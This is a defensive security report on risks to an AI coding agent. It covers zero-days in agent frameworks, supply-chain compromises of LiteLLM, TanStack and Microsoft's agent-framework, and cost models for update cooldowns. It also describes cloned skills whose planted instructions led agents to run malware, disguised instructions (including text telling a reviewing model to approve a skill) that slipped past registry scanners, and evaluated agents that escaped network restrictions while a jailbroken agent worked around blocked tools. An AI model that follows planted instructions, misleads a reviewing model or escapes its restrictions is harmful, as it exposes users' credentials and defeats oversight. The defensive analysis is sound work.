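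Patching still helps when attackers exploit a flaw before its patch is released. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software through a zero-day in 2025, and three more used the flaw after Microsoft released patches in late July. A prompt update would have come too late to stop the first two groups, but in time to stop at least some of the later attacks. Installing every update immediately has its own risk, however, because updates can carry an attacker's code.

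### Flaws in the software agents are built from

Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI software between January 2025 and August 2026, and developers or researchers disclosed more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Attackers had used only a handful of these flaws by the end of September, when Google said it had not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. The low number is weak evidence that the software is hard to attack, because attackers may still have easier targets.

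More than half of the 2026 flaws (782) were in orchestration frameworks, which developers use to build harnesses. Frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise include blocks that run code, and attackers try to reach those blocks through injected text or a doctored workflow file. Removing the blocks would prevent this, but some workflows need them.

In December 2025, the maintainers of langchain-core, the central library of the LangChain framework, disclosed a different type of flaw, CVE-2025-68664. The library can save its objects as text and read them back later, but it didn't reliably distinguish its own saved objects from outside data with the same structure. It could therefore treat an attacker's data as a trusted object and expose secrets stored in the program's environment. Operators couldn't have found the flaw by reviewing their settings, but keeping the agent's credentials in a broker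 would have left far fewer secrets for an attacker to steal.

The connection between an agent and its tool servers has flaws of its own. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) lists 23 types of attack, including taking over an open session and replaying old messages. None of the three security benchmarks it examines tests for either. The program that makes the connection can also be flawed. In July 2025, JFrog researchers disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, which connects agents to remote tool servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the agent's machine.

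Acharya and Gupta also compared 12 defences and found that none covers more than 34% of the attacks on their list, while their own combined design covers 91% in theory. These percentages weight rare and common attacks equally, so they don't measure how many attacks a defence would stop.

Companies that run their own models or gateways have another layer of software to secure. Researchers disclosed 212 flaws in this software in the first eight months of 2026, including in vLLM and Ollama, which run models, and in LiteLLM, a gateway. Nearly a quarter involved an interface without authentication or a server that an outsider could use to send requests into the internal network. Ordinary hardening deals well with missing authentication but does less about flaws such as CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM. Attackers have used that flaw, which lets them run commands on the host and steal keys.

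### How much code each boundary exposes

An attacker who gets code running inside the agent's environment still has to get past the software that confines it, but that software can have zero-days too. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three VMware flaws that attackers had already used. Together, they allowed code with administrator rights in a virtual machine to escape to the host. SC Media reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past their network restrictions and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

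One way to compare boundaries is by how much code an attacker inside them can target. Programs use system calls to request operations from the operating system's kernel, such as opening a file. Each available call gives an attacker some kernel code to test for flaws.

| Boundary | Code exposed to an attacker inside | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The host's Linux kernel | More than 300 system calls |
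| Container with Docker's default filter | The same kernel and the software that starts containers | About 44 fewer system calls |
| gVisor sandbox | A second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most calls itself | Far fewer calls to the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine run by QEMU | Simulated devices, plus KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines | More than 1.4 million lines in QEMU and about 120,000 in KVM |
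| Virtual machine run by Firecracker | A few simulated devices, plus KVM | About 50,000 lines in Firecracker and the same 120,000 in KVM |

The filter figures come from Docker's documentation, and the line counts come from a 2020 paper by Firecracker's developers at Amazon. Firecracker with KVM has about a ninth as much code as QEMU with KVM by that count. The ratio is only a rough guide, because an operator can leave out most of QEMU's devices and an attacker can reach only some of the remaining lines. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, whereas a container shares the host's, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw inside a virtual machine still has to get through its boundary to reach the host.

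A smaller boundary doesn't protect the layers underneath it. Charrier and colleagues examined the browser sandbox escapes found in 2025 and saw that all of them exploited the operating system or hardware components below the sandbox, and none used a flaw in the general sandbox code. The browser makers had hardened their own code well enough that attackers targeted those components instead. An operator who moves an agent from a container to Firecracker should expect attackers to make a similar shift.

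An operator can also isolate a single risky component. On Samsung phones, a background service automatically scanned new pictures with an image-reading library that ran with all the service's permissions, so one flaw in the library exposed every picture and video in the phone's shared media store. The library also lacked standard protections that make memory flaws harder to exploit. Charrier and colleagues have not confirmed that attackers used this particular flaw as a zero-day, but two other flaws with the same conditions were zero-days.

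Much the same applies to the coding agent's archive library. The company could unpack each attachment in a small sandbox with no network access or credentials, then pass only the extracted files to the agent. The zero-day would still work, but the attacker would control only a sandbox containing nothing but their own archive. To reach the agent, they would need a second exploit, either against the sandbox or in one of the extracted files.

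### Zero-days made with AI

In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that a criminal group had probably written with AI. The flaw was in an open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. A developer had built in a trust assumption that contradicted the tool's login rules, so an attacker with a valid password could skip the second login step. Google helped the vendor disclose the flaw before the group could carry out a planned mass attack.

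The evidence that AI was involved came from the exploit's code. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* lists tutorial-style comments, an invented severity score and textbook formatting. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* notes that this was the first such exploit anyone had found, but probably not the first one made.

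Amazon provided stronger evidence in November, when it reported that AI agents had found a zero-day themselves and used it to take over a university server in East Asia. The attacker ran the agents on Cairn, an open-source security testing framework, and gave them a list of addresses and a goal. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the operation began on 8 September 2026 and that the agents failed for nearly a full day. They then turned to MONAI Label, an AI program for annotating medical images. They went from examining its interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and later gained full control.

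Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. It has only moderate confidence in the attacker's link to China, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*. Amazon could read the agents' records because the attacker had left a Cairn control panel open to the internet without a login. A more careful attacker might have left no public trace, so zero-day counts depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. This attack had already happened when Google wrote at the end of September that it had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure.

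According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), the maintainers published an advisory on 18 November and a fixed version on 22 November, more than ten weeks after the attack. No patching schedule could have helped the university during that time. The article also gives the maintainers' advice to operators, which is not to expose the server to untrusted networks, to require a login, and to run the program under an account with few rights. Keeping the server off the internet would probably have stopped this attack, and a restricted account would have limited the damage, even though nobody knew about the flaw.

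The case therefore supports the prevention-first position for a service that strangers don't need to reach, but much less for an agent that takes in strangers' files as part of its work.

AI agents also exploit old flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an intrusion that Malbear Labs reported on 8 November 2026. The attacker's agent got in through a Cisco flaw fixed in August, then used flaws from 2020 and 2013 to go further. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. Malbear relied on the agent's own records and doesn't say whether any victim confirmed them. If the records are accurate, prompt patching would have closed all the flaws the agent is known to have used, but blocking individual tools only delayed it.

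AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tested its security agent on 37 recently disclosed flaws, and the agent exploited 33. It received each target's address and a one-line hint. This suggests that attackers with similar agents could quickly turn a disclosure into a working attack. The result is weak evidence about whether agents can find zero-days, because the hints were about already known flaws and because AWS was testing its own product.

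### Whether faster discovery helps defenders more

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they also have access to the source code and the authority to fix it. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Those 14 included only one of the 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

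The 1.3% exploitation rate for flaws found with AI is about the same as VulnCheck's rate for all flaws, so flaws found with AI are not being exploited unusually often. But the rate can't show that defenders are ahead, because researchers credit AI when they publish a finding, while an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to announce it.

A defender's discovery can also lead attackers to exploit a flaw before customers patch it. An AI research agent found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Customers who installed the fix in three days were safer from those groups than before, but those who took two weeks were probably in more danger. AI can help produce patches sooner, but each operator still has to install them.

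An opinion article in IT Brief UK makes a more hopeful argument. Attackers value a zero-day because few people know about it. If many defenders scan the same code, one of them is more likely to find the flaw independently, so it stays secret for less time. The argument holds only if defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws, which researchers could test.

Two teams could estimate how many flaws a program has by scanning it separately and comparing their lists. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is *ab*/*m*. If the teams find 60 and 50 flaws with 30 in common, the estimate is 100, and they have found 80 of them. If only three are in common, the estimate is 1,000, and they have found 107. The first result would support Bobby Holley's claim that defenders can find all the flaws, and the second would count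 heavily against it. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Two teams using similar models would probably find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

Researchers also need to know what attackers find. Each time somebody catches an attacker using a zero-day, the maintainer could publish whether a defender had already reported it, and when. Anthropic's dated hashes could help prove this for its own findings. If defenders had reported a growing share of these flaws before the first attack, they would be gaining on attackers in finding flaws, and the remaining problem would be slow fixes.

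The most direct test would compare zero-day attacks on projects that use AI to scan their code with attacks on similar projects that don't. Firefox would suit the first group because Mozilla has already published how many flaws it fixed. Researchers would have to monitor both groups equally well, or better detection in the scanned projects could make them look less safe.

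## Whether checks catch a compromised supplier

Before installing a release, an operator can check who published it, which process built it and whether its contents look malicious. In four attacks during 2026, malicious releases got past such checks. Three of the attacks put malicious code into ordinary packages. The fourth used skills containing a malicious English instruction for the agent to run a command. Most scanners find malicious code more reliably than malicious instructions, so the two need separate treatment.

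### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

The LiteLLM gateway's developers ran the Trivy security scanner in the automated system that built their releases. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), that system also held the token for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software. Anyone who controlled the scanner could therefore steal the token.

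A group known as TeamPCP gained that control through Trivy's automation. GitHub can start a project's automated jobs when an outsider proposes a change, and some of these jobs run with the project's privileges. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the compromise to such a job. According to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March and redirected 75 version labels on Trivy's build component, though Badlani and Bansal count 76.

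Five days later, the group used the stolen token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Rankiteo's *LiteLLM and Berri AI* reports that LiteLLM's accounts had two-factor login, but the token worked without it. Inspecting the source code on GitHub would not have helped either. 4o4-ai, relaying an analysis by Mozilla AI, says the attackers altered only the packages on PyPI.

The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys that give remote access to other machines. In version 1.82.7, it ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. But Willison (2026) found in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware, even if no program used LiteLLM.

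The malware in LiteLLM would have run silently if it had not contained a bug. A tool server running in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency of one of its own dependencies. The bug caused the malware to launch copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory, which led the firm FutureSearch to investigate.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. By then, installers had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 over that period, so a little under half of the installs took the newest version. Most of the others were presumably pinned to an older version and received a clean file. These figures help measure the effect of pinning, but they don't measure the number of victims, because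 build machines often install the same package many times.

LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing, in which the registry recognises a project's build process and gives it a short-lived token, so the project has no long-lived token to lose. Releases can also carry attestations. But TanStack was already using trusted publishing when attackers compromised it in May.

### TanStack's valid attestations, May 2026

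On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). One of the packages, a routing library, has 12.7 million downloads a week.

The advisory GitLab published describes an attack that combined three known weaknesses. As with Trivy, an outsider's proposed change could start a job with too much privilege. The attacker used that job to put malicious files in TanStack's build cache, which stores files for later builds to reuse. TanStack's genuine release process then loaded those files, and the attacker's code copied the short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory. The maintainers say, in an account reposted in traeai's *Postmortem*, that the attacker stole no npm tokens.

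All 84 malicious versions had valid provenance attestations. Security Horror (2026), a blog, explains that each attestation correctly identified the workflow, repository and branch that had produced the package. An installer that compared these with the expected values, as it should, would have accepted every version.

The attestation didn't show that the package came only from the code on that branch, that the maintainers' code alone had controlled the build, or that a maintainer had decided to publish a release. It gave no assurance about the cached files. The attack didn't need to change the source, so a reviewer could have read the whole branch without finding anything wrong.

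The packages were published as meeting SLSA Build Level 3, but the shared cache let an outsider's job affect the release build, so the required isolation had arguably failed. Software that verifies an attestation can check the signature and the stated workflow but can't detect this kind of failure.

A second build on a clean machine, without the shared cache, would probably have produced different files and exposed the tampering. PyPI also recommends that projects require a person to approve each release. That would stop an unexpected release, but an attacker already inside the build could wait for one the maintainers approve.

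An outside researcher reported the malicious versions about 20 minutes after they appeared, according to devtake, and the security firm Socket phoned the maintainers at around the same time. TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases and wrote in its postmortem, "We learned about the compromise from a third party."

The TanStack releases were part of a wider attack by TeamPCP using a self-spreading worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the worm used hijacked build tokens to publish through packages that people already trusted. The worm also left code in the settings files of AI coding assistants (Borecraft, 2026).

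The worm reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took what TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* describes as limited credential material from internal code repositories. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. It still replaced the certificates that identify its applications as genuine, and Mac users had to install updated versions by 12 June.

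The worm hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on the day of the TanStack releases. Grafana gave Mandiant access to its logs, and Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code that reaches Grafana's users.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Microsoft's agent-framework is an open-source Python toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Version 1.26.2 appeared two minutes later and stayed online for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The attackers evidently still had publishing access after PyPI blocked their first release.

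The entry route remains uncertain. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, relaying The Register, reports that somebody gained access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Microsoft doesn't confirm this in its quoted statement, saying only that it made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that the framework's source code was still closed at the end of November.

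Both versions would have passed a check of the name or publisher because they came from Microsoft's genuine publishing account. They would also have passed a test of whether the software worked, because they installed the framework's genuine core and ran the malware in the background. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever Python started, as the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 did. In the second release, the attackers restored one of Microsoft's original files and moved their startup code to a new file, which made the change harder to spot.

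Three security firms, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught the releases. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* also credits researchers at OpenSourceMalware. Lock files record exact versions, so an operator who installed strictly from one made before 17 November would still have received the clean version 1.26.0. The article's claim that lock files would not have protected users therefore seems too pessimistic.

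TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's average rate. Nobody has published a count for the two malicious versions, and the real figure could be lower because a pinned installation would have fetched an older version.

The malware collected stored secrets from files and from up to 300 other running programs. It also requested fresh tokens from cloud services. A cloud provider can give a virtual machine its own identity, which a program on the machine can use to request short-lived tokens without a password. Version 1.26.2 made similar requests to GitHub's build service. StepSecurity cautions that the code attempts these requests, but nobody has confirmed that it obtained any tokens.

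Moving the coding agent's keys to a broker wouldn't fully protect it from such malware. If the agent's virtual machine has a cloud identity with broad permissions, malicious code can use that identity to request its own token. The company should remove the identity or limit it to the permissions the agent needs.

Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that with an internal package store, disposable build machines, short-lived credentials and egress control, a compromised package has "very little to steal and nowhere to send it". Egress control alone would probably have worked here, because the malware sent everything to a public web-request testing service that few agents would need to contact.

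### Cloned skills on skills.sh, July and August 2026

skills.sh is a public registry of agent skills run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July 2026, an attacker set up a GitHub organisation whose name resembled that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's code and skills into it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what followed. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless, so anyone who reviewed them that day would have been right to approve them.

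On 11 July, the attacker added an installation guide to seven places in the collection. The guide instructed agents to download and run a program from a server with a convincing name. By the end of that day, the registry showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills and listed one of them among its most popular. The skills stayed available for another 22 days.

The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. It sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing, and other skills in the collection referred to the same guide. Someone who read only a main file could therefore miss the command. The agent fetched the harmful program from the attacker's server when it followed the guide, so the program wasn't in the skill. On Linux and Mac machines, the program searched 127 locations for keys, passwords and settings, including those of AI coding tools.

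Zenity found the skills late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a test environment to see what they did. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete their own copies.

The registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs by then. That isn't the number of victims, because one user can install several skills and some installs happened before the skills turned malicious. One of the copies already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, surprisingly many for a three-day-old imitation, so some installs may not have been made by people.

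The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI with much the same credential-stealing code. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills lasted more than 200 times as long as the longer-lived package, perhaps partly because more people scan PyPI.

One of the two packages exposed another weakness in provenance. Its public source code was a decoy, and its automated release process published a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A check that the package came from the project's release process would have passed, even though that process had not built the package from the public source.

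### How disguised instructions get past a registry

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested whether a registry's checks could detect malicious instructions. They built a local copy of the scanning system used by ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. The system applies fixed rules, has a language model review the text, and submits the files to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. It then rates each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub blocks only malicious skills and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning.

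Saha and colleagues started with 47 skills that had passed every check and made two versions of each, adding a different malicious instruction to each version, for a total of 94 test skills. For example, an instruction might tell an email skill to obey any message from a particular sender. They then tried four ways of disguising the instructions.

| How the skill presents the instruction | Share that avoids a block |
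|---|---|
| Plainly, with no disguise | About 32% |
| With added text that tells the reviewing model to approve the skill | 36.5% |
| As steps in a checklist for completing the task | 66.3% |
| In the language of routine automation | 73.9% |
| In a part of a long file that the reviewing model doesn't read | 100% |

The low end of the 36.5% to 100% range is little worse than the result with no disguise, so the reviewing model was fairly good at resisting direct attempts to influence it. It did much worse when the instruction sounded like normal work. A simple remedy for the 100% result is to make the model read the whole file, in sections if necessary.

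A registry could also block suspicious skills. This would have stopped every plain version, because the scanner rated none of them clean, but 23.9% of the checklist versions would still have got through. The stricter rule might also block up to half of the most popular skills. Saha and colleagues began with 100 popular skills, and only 47 were both in English and clean on every check.

These results cover the scanner's verdicts, not whether agents would have followed the disguised instructions. The scanner was also a copy of ClawHub's, although Saha and colleagues compared its verdicts with ClawHub's own reports.

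They also found that agents are poor judges of which skill to trust. Given two skills that did the same job, agents chose the one with an added sentence of self-praise or reassurance 77.6% of the time on average. An agent that selects its own skills may therefore prefer the attacker's version.

### What detectors catch, and what they flag by mistake

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, compared nine detection tools, some in more than one configuration, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills presumed harmless. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated most of the rest with a language model. They kept a generated skill only if it showed its malicious behaviour when a coding agent ran it in a sandbox or, for instruction attacks, if the agent recognised the attack and refused. Some of the instruction attacks had therefore never succeeded.

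The table separates malicious code from malicious instructions.

| Detector | Malicious code caught | Malicious instructions caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

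In the detailed results of *MalSkillBench*, Sentry's scanner caught nearly all the instruction attacks, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the strongest detector collapses on them. The scanner also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills. If about 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the survey Bhardwaj cites, a batch of 10,000 would contain about 16 malicious skills. Sentry's scanner would find nearly all of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless skills, while VirusTotal would find three or four and flag about 10 harmless skills.

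Guo and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the fact that a harmless skill may also install a helper program, ask for a token or tell the agent how to reply. To judge whether such a step is malicious, the scanner has to decide whether the skill's advertised task justifies it. Fixed rules can't do this well, and language models often get it wrong.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 older scanners designed for either software packages or prompt injection. Each scanner either caught few malicious skills or flagged most of the harmless ones, and one flagged every skill in the test. Combining a package scanner with an injection detector mostly added their false alarms together.

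A detector's score also depends heavily on the attacks in the test. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of those from public sources. Two accounts had published 81% of the public ones, and most used the same trick of presenting malware as a prerequisite. VirusTotal would rank among the best skill detectors in a test based only on known attacks, even though it misses most other kinds. SkillGate's catch rate may be similarly sensitive to the choice of attacks.

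Attackers are already moving away from methods that antivirus programs recognise. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, has found marketplace skills that evade some kinds of malware detection by using the agent's own actions to carry out financial schemes.

### Dependencies that a reviewer never sees

A clean skill can also depend on something compromised. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills. About 37% directly used another skill, a software package or an outside service, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring dependencies. The rest mentioned them in the instructions or scripts, if at all.

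A skill can depend on far more software than it lists. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but its full dependencies included 1,754 packages. Skill names are little help in tracing dependencies, since 59% of skills share a name with at least one other, usually with different contents.

Jia and colleagues then searched these dependencies for signs of danger. Of the 6,097 skills with a pattern associated with downloading and running remote code, 64% had it only in their dependencies, so a reviewer who read only the skill itself would have missed it. Such patterns don't prove an attack, because many legitimate installers also download and run remote code.

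Known malicious skills are better evidence, and the share for them was much lower. They were present in or reachable from 194 skills, 26 of which (13.4%) were connected to them only through a dependency. One passage in the study describes this as 13.4% of skills, but the figure is a share of the 194 affected skills, not of all 1.43 million. Copies of skills already reported as malicious remained available for others to use, which is still a concern.

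The company with the coding agent should therefore review everything a skill brings with it, not just its main file. Existing tools can list a package's dependencies, but the company may have to run a skill in an isolated environment and record what it installs and contacts, much as Zenity did.

### What the checks still do

Supporters of these checks can reply that the most sophisticated attacks are a poor test, because many attackers make simple mistakes. AutoDoc Security Notes, a blog, gives the example of Axios, a JavaScript library whose maintainers publish through a verified build process. An attacker with a stolen token pushed malicious versions by hand, so those versions had no provenance, and an installer that required it would have refused them. LiteLLM's users can now require provenance too, since the project has adopted trusted publishing.

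Crude attacks are also common enough to make simple scanners worthwhile. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the publicly collected skills that delivered malware, the largest group by far, and flagged only four in 4,000 harmless skills. An operator can automatically scan every component this way and reserve slower reviews for those that request credentials or run commands.

The records also help after an attack. TanStack's attestations didn't stop the malicious releases, but they indicated that the releases had come from the project's own build process and not from a maintainer's laptop, so investigators knew where to look. A company with complete lock files and build logs can find out within minutes whether any of its machines installed agent-framework 1.26.1. Without those records, it may have to treat every machine as compromised. Few operators can check skills this way, because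 so few skills declare their dependencies.

Pinning would have helped in all four cases if the operator had recorded a clean version and its hash before the attack. It doesn't require anyone to recognise malware or judge whether an instruction is safe. It must cover indirect dependencies, since LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's machine as an indirect dependency of a tool server. Pinning would not protect someone who first installed the Paperclip skills after 11 July. And each time the company moves a pin to get a fix, it has to rely on the other checks or wait for somebody else to find any problem in the new version.

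## Whether to install updates at once or wait

Pinning protects the coding agent from poisoned new releases, but it also delays fixes for known flaws. The company therefore has to decide when to update each pin, because installing every update immediately or delaying them all would increase one of these risks.

Automatic updates can spread a compromised release within minutes. On 31 March 2026, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of the JavaScript library Axios. According to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, GitHub's update bot Dependabot moved a public project to one of them five minutes later. At least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version.

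### How cooldowns work

A package manager applies a cooldown, or minimum age for new releases, when it chooses which versions to install. An update bot applies it before proposing a dependency update for a person or an automatic rule to accept. The bot's cooldown doesn't apply when the coding agent runs the package manager itself, so the company also needs to set a cooldown in the package manager.

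Most of these settings are recent. The survey *package managers need to cool down* (2026) found them in all the main JavaScript and Python installers, but they were still only under discussion for Go. The table shows how some common tools behaved in late 2026. The figure for Yarn comes from JFrog's help page *ARTIFACTORY*.

| Tool | Default wait | How a security fix gets through |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm (JavaScript) | One day | The operator lists the package or exact version as an exception |
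| Yarn (JavaScript) | One day in recent versions | The operator lists the package as an exception |
| npm (JavaScript) | None | The operator lists the package as an exception |
| Bundler (Ruby) | None unless set | The operator sets the wait to zero for that installation |
| Dependabot (update bot) | Three days | Automatically |
| Renovate (update bot) | Three days for npm packages in its recommended settings | Automatically |

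The cooldowns in pnpm, npm and Bundler cover a project's indirect dependencies as well as the ones it lists directly. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* recommends setting a cooldown in the package manager too, because an update can bring in indirect dependencies that Renovate doesn't check.

By default, pnpm avoids package versions published less than a day ago, but it installs one anyway if the requested range contains nothing older. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, the rule becomes strict only if the operator sets the wait explicitly, though the value can still be one day. By default, pnpm also skips the check when a registry doesn't supply publication dates, as some private mirrors don't. The company should therefore confirm that its internal mirror supplies them.

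Tools can misjudge a release's age even when dates are available. For components distributed as tagged versions of source code, some tools use the date of the underlying code rather than the release date. Dependabot would let a component tagged 100 days ago but released yesterday through a seven-day cooldown. Renovate may also accept new code immediately if someone moves an existing version tag to it, much as Trivy's attacker did.

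Few projects used Dependabot's cooldown feature before GitHub introduced a default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 had set a cooldown, most often of seven days, and none of them had abandoned it entirely. GitHub announced the three-day default in July in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

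### How long malicious releases stay available

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has the most detailed figures on how long malicious releases stay online. It reconstructs 41 releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026. In each attack, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a new version of an existing package. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known time was 2.5 days, and one release has no known removal time. According to pnpm's documentation, most malicious releases are removed within an hour, which looks optimistic by comparison.

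Santos-Grueiro also counted 4,229 malicious versions in npm security advisories and measured how soon an advisory appeared.

| Wait | Reconstructed releases kept out | npm versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 (88%) | 76% |
| 3 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | Between 76% and 83% |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 83% |
| 14 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | Between 83% and 90% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 90% |

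Santos-Grueiro didn't report results for three and 14 days separately, so those entries are inferred from the other results. The reconstructed attacks are well documented, and many hit popular packages, which people watch closely, so the results for them probably overstate how much waiting protects users of an obscure library. The advisory figures probably understate the protection, because an advisory often appears after the registry has removed the release. A smaller review by the security engineer William Woodruff, an advocate of cooldowns, found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

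All these figures omit undiscovered attacks, which makes cooldowns look more effective than they are, because a short wait can't stop an attack that nobody notices. The number of such attacks is unknown, but if there had been 10 alongside the 41 known malicious releases, a seven-day wait would have kept out 40 of 51, or 78%. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils, for example, had spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust.

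Google's threat analysts observe that people discover malicious open-source packages much faster than traditional supply-chain compromises. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. A 14-day wait would also have been too short to protect against the cloned Paperclip skills, which stayed available for 22 days after they turned malicious.

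Attackers may also delay their malware until the waiting period has passed, according to a warning from the monitoring company Datadog quoted in ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns*. ActiveState expects this to become normal once waiting periods are common. A delay would hide the malware from researchers who run a package and observe its behaviour, but a scanner could still read the code in the package unless the attacker fetched the harmful part from a server later.

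### What a seven-day delay costs the coding agent

The best policy depends on how often releases are malicious and how quickly attackers exploit known flaws. Suppose the company installs 1,000 package releases a year, counting indirect dependencies. Each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, and a malicious release captures the agent if the company installs it before anyone detects it. Twenty of the 1,000 releases fix security flaws, and each flaw gives attackers a 0.01% chance per day of capturing the agent until the company installs the fix. These probabilities are illustrative.

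Let *m* be the share of malicious releases that nobody has detected by the end of the wait, and *a* the chance that attackers exploit a given flaw during it. Then:

expected captures per year = 1,000 × (1/10,000) × *m* + 20 × *a*

If the company installs updates immediately, *m* is 1 and *a* is 0, so it should expect 0.1 captures a year, or 10 in 100 years. For a seven-day wait, Santos-Grueiro's advisory figures give *m* = 0.17. The flaws then add 20 × 0.0007 = 0.014, which brings the total to about 0.031 captures a year.

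The last column of the table assumes that attackers are already exploiting one of each year's 20 flaws and have a 2% chance per day of capturing this agent.

| Policy | Expected captures in 100 years, ordinary flaws only | With one flaw a year under active attack |
|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Wait one day for everything | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Wait seven days for everything | 3.1 | 16.2 |
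| Wait seven days, but install security fixes at once | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The chance that a flaw is exploited during the wait is therefore the input most likely to change the answer. Waiting seven days for every update is worse than installing immediately if that chance averages more than about 0.4% per flaw. Google's exploitation rate for early 2026 was 0.23%, and the chance that a typical flaw is used against any one agent should be lower still. But the chance can be far above 0.4% for a flaw under active attack, particularly one that strangers can reach, like the one in the archive library.

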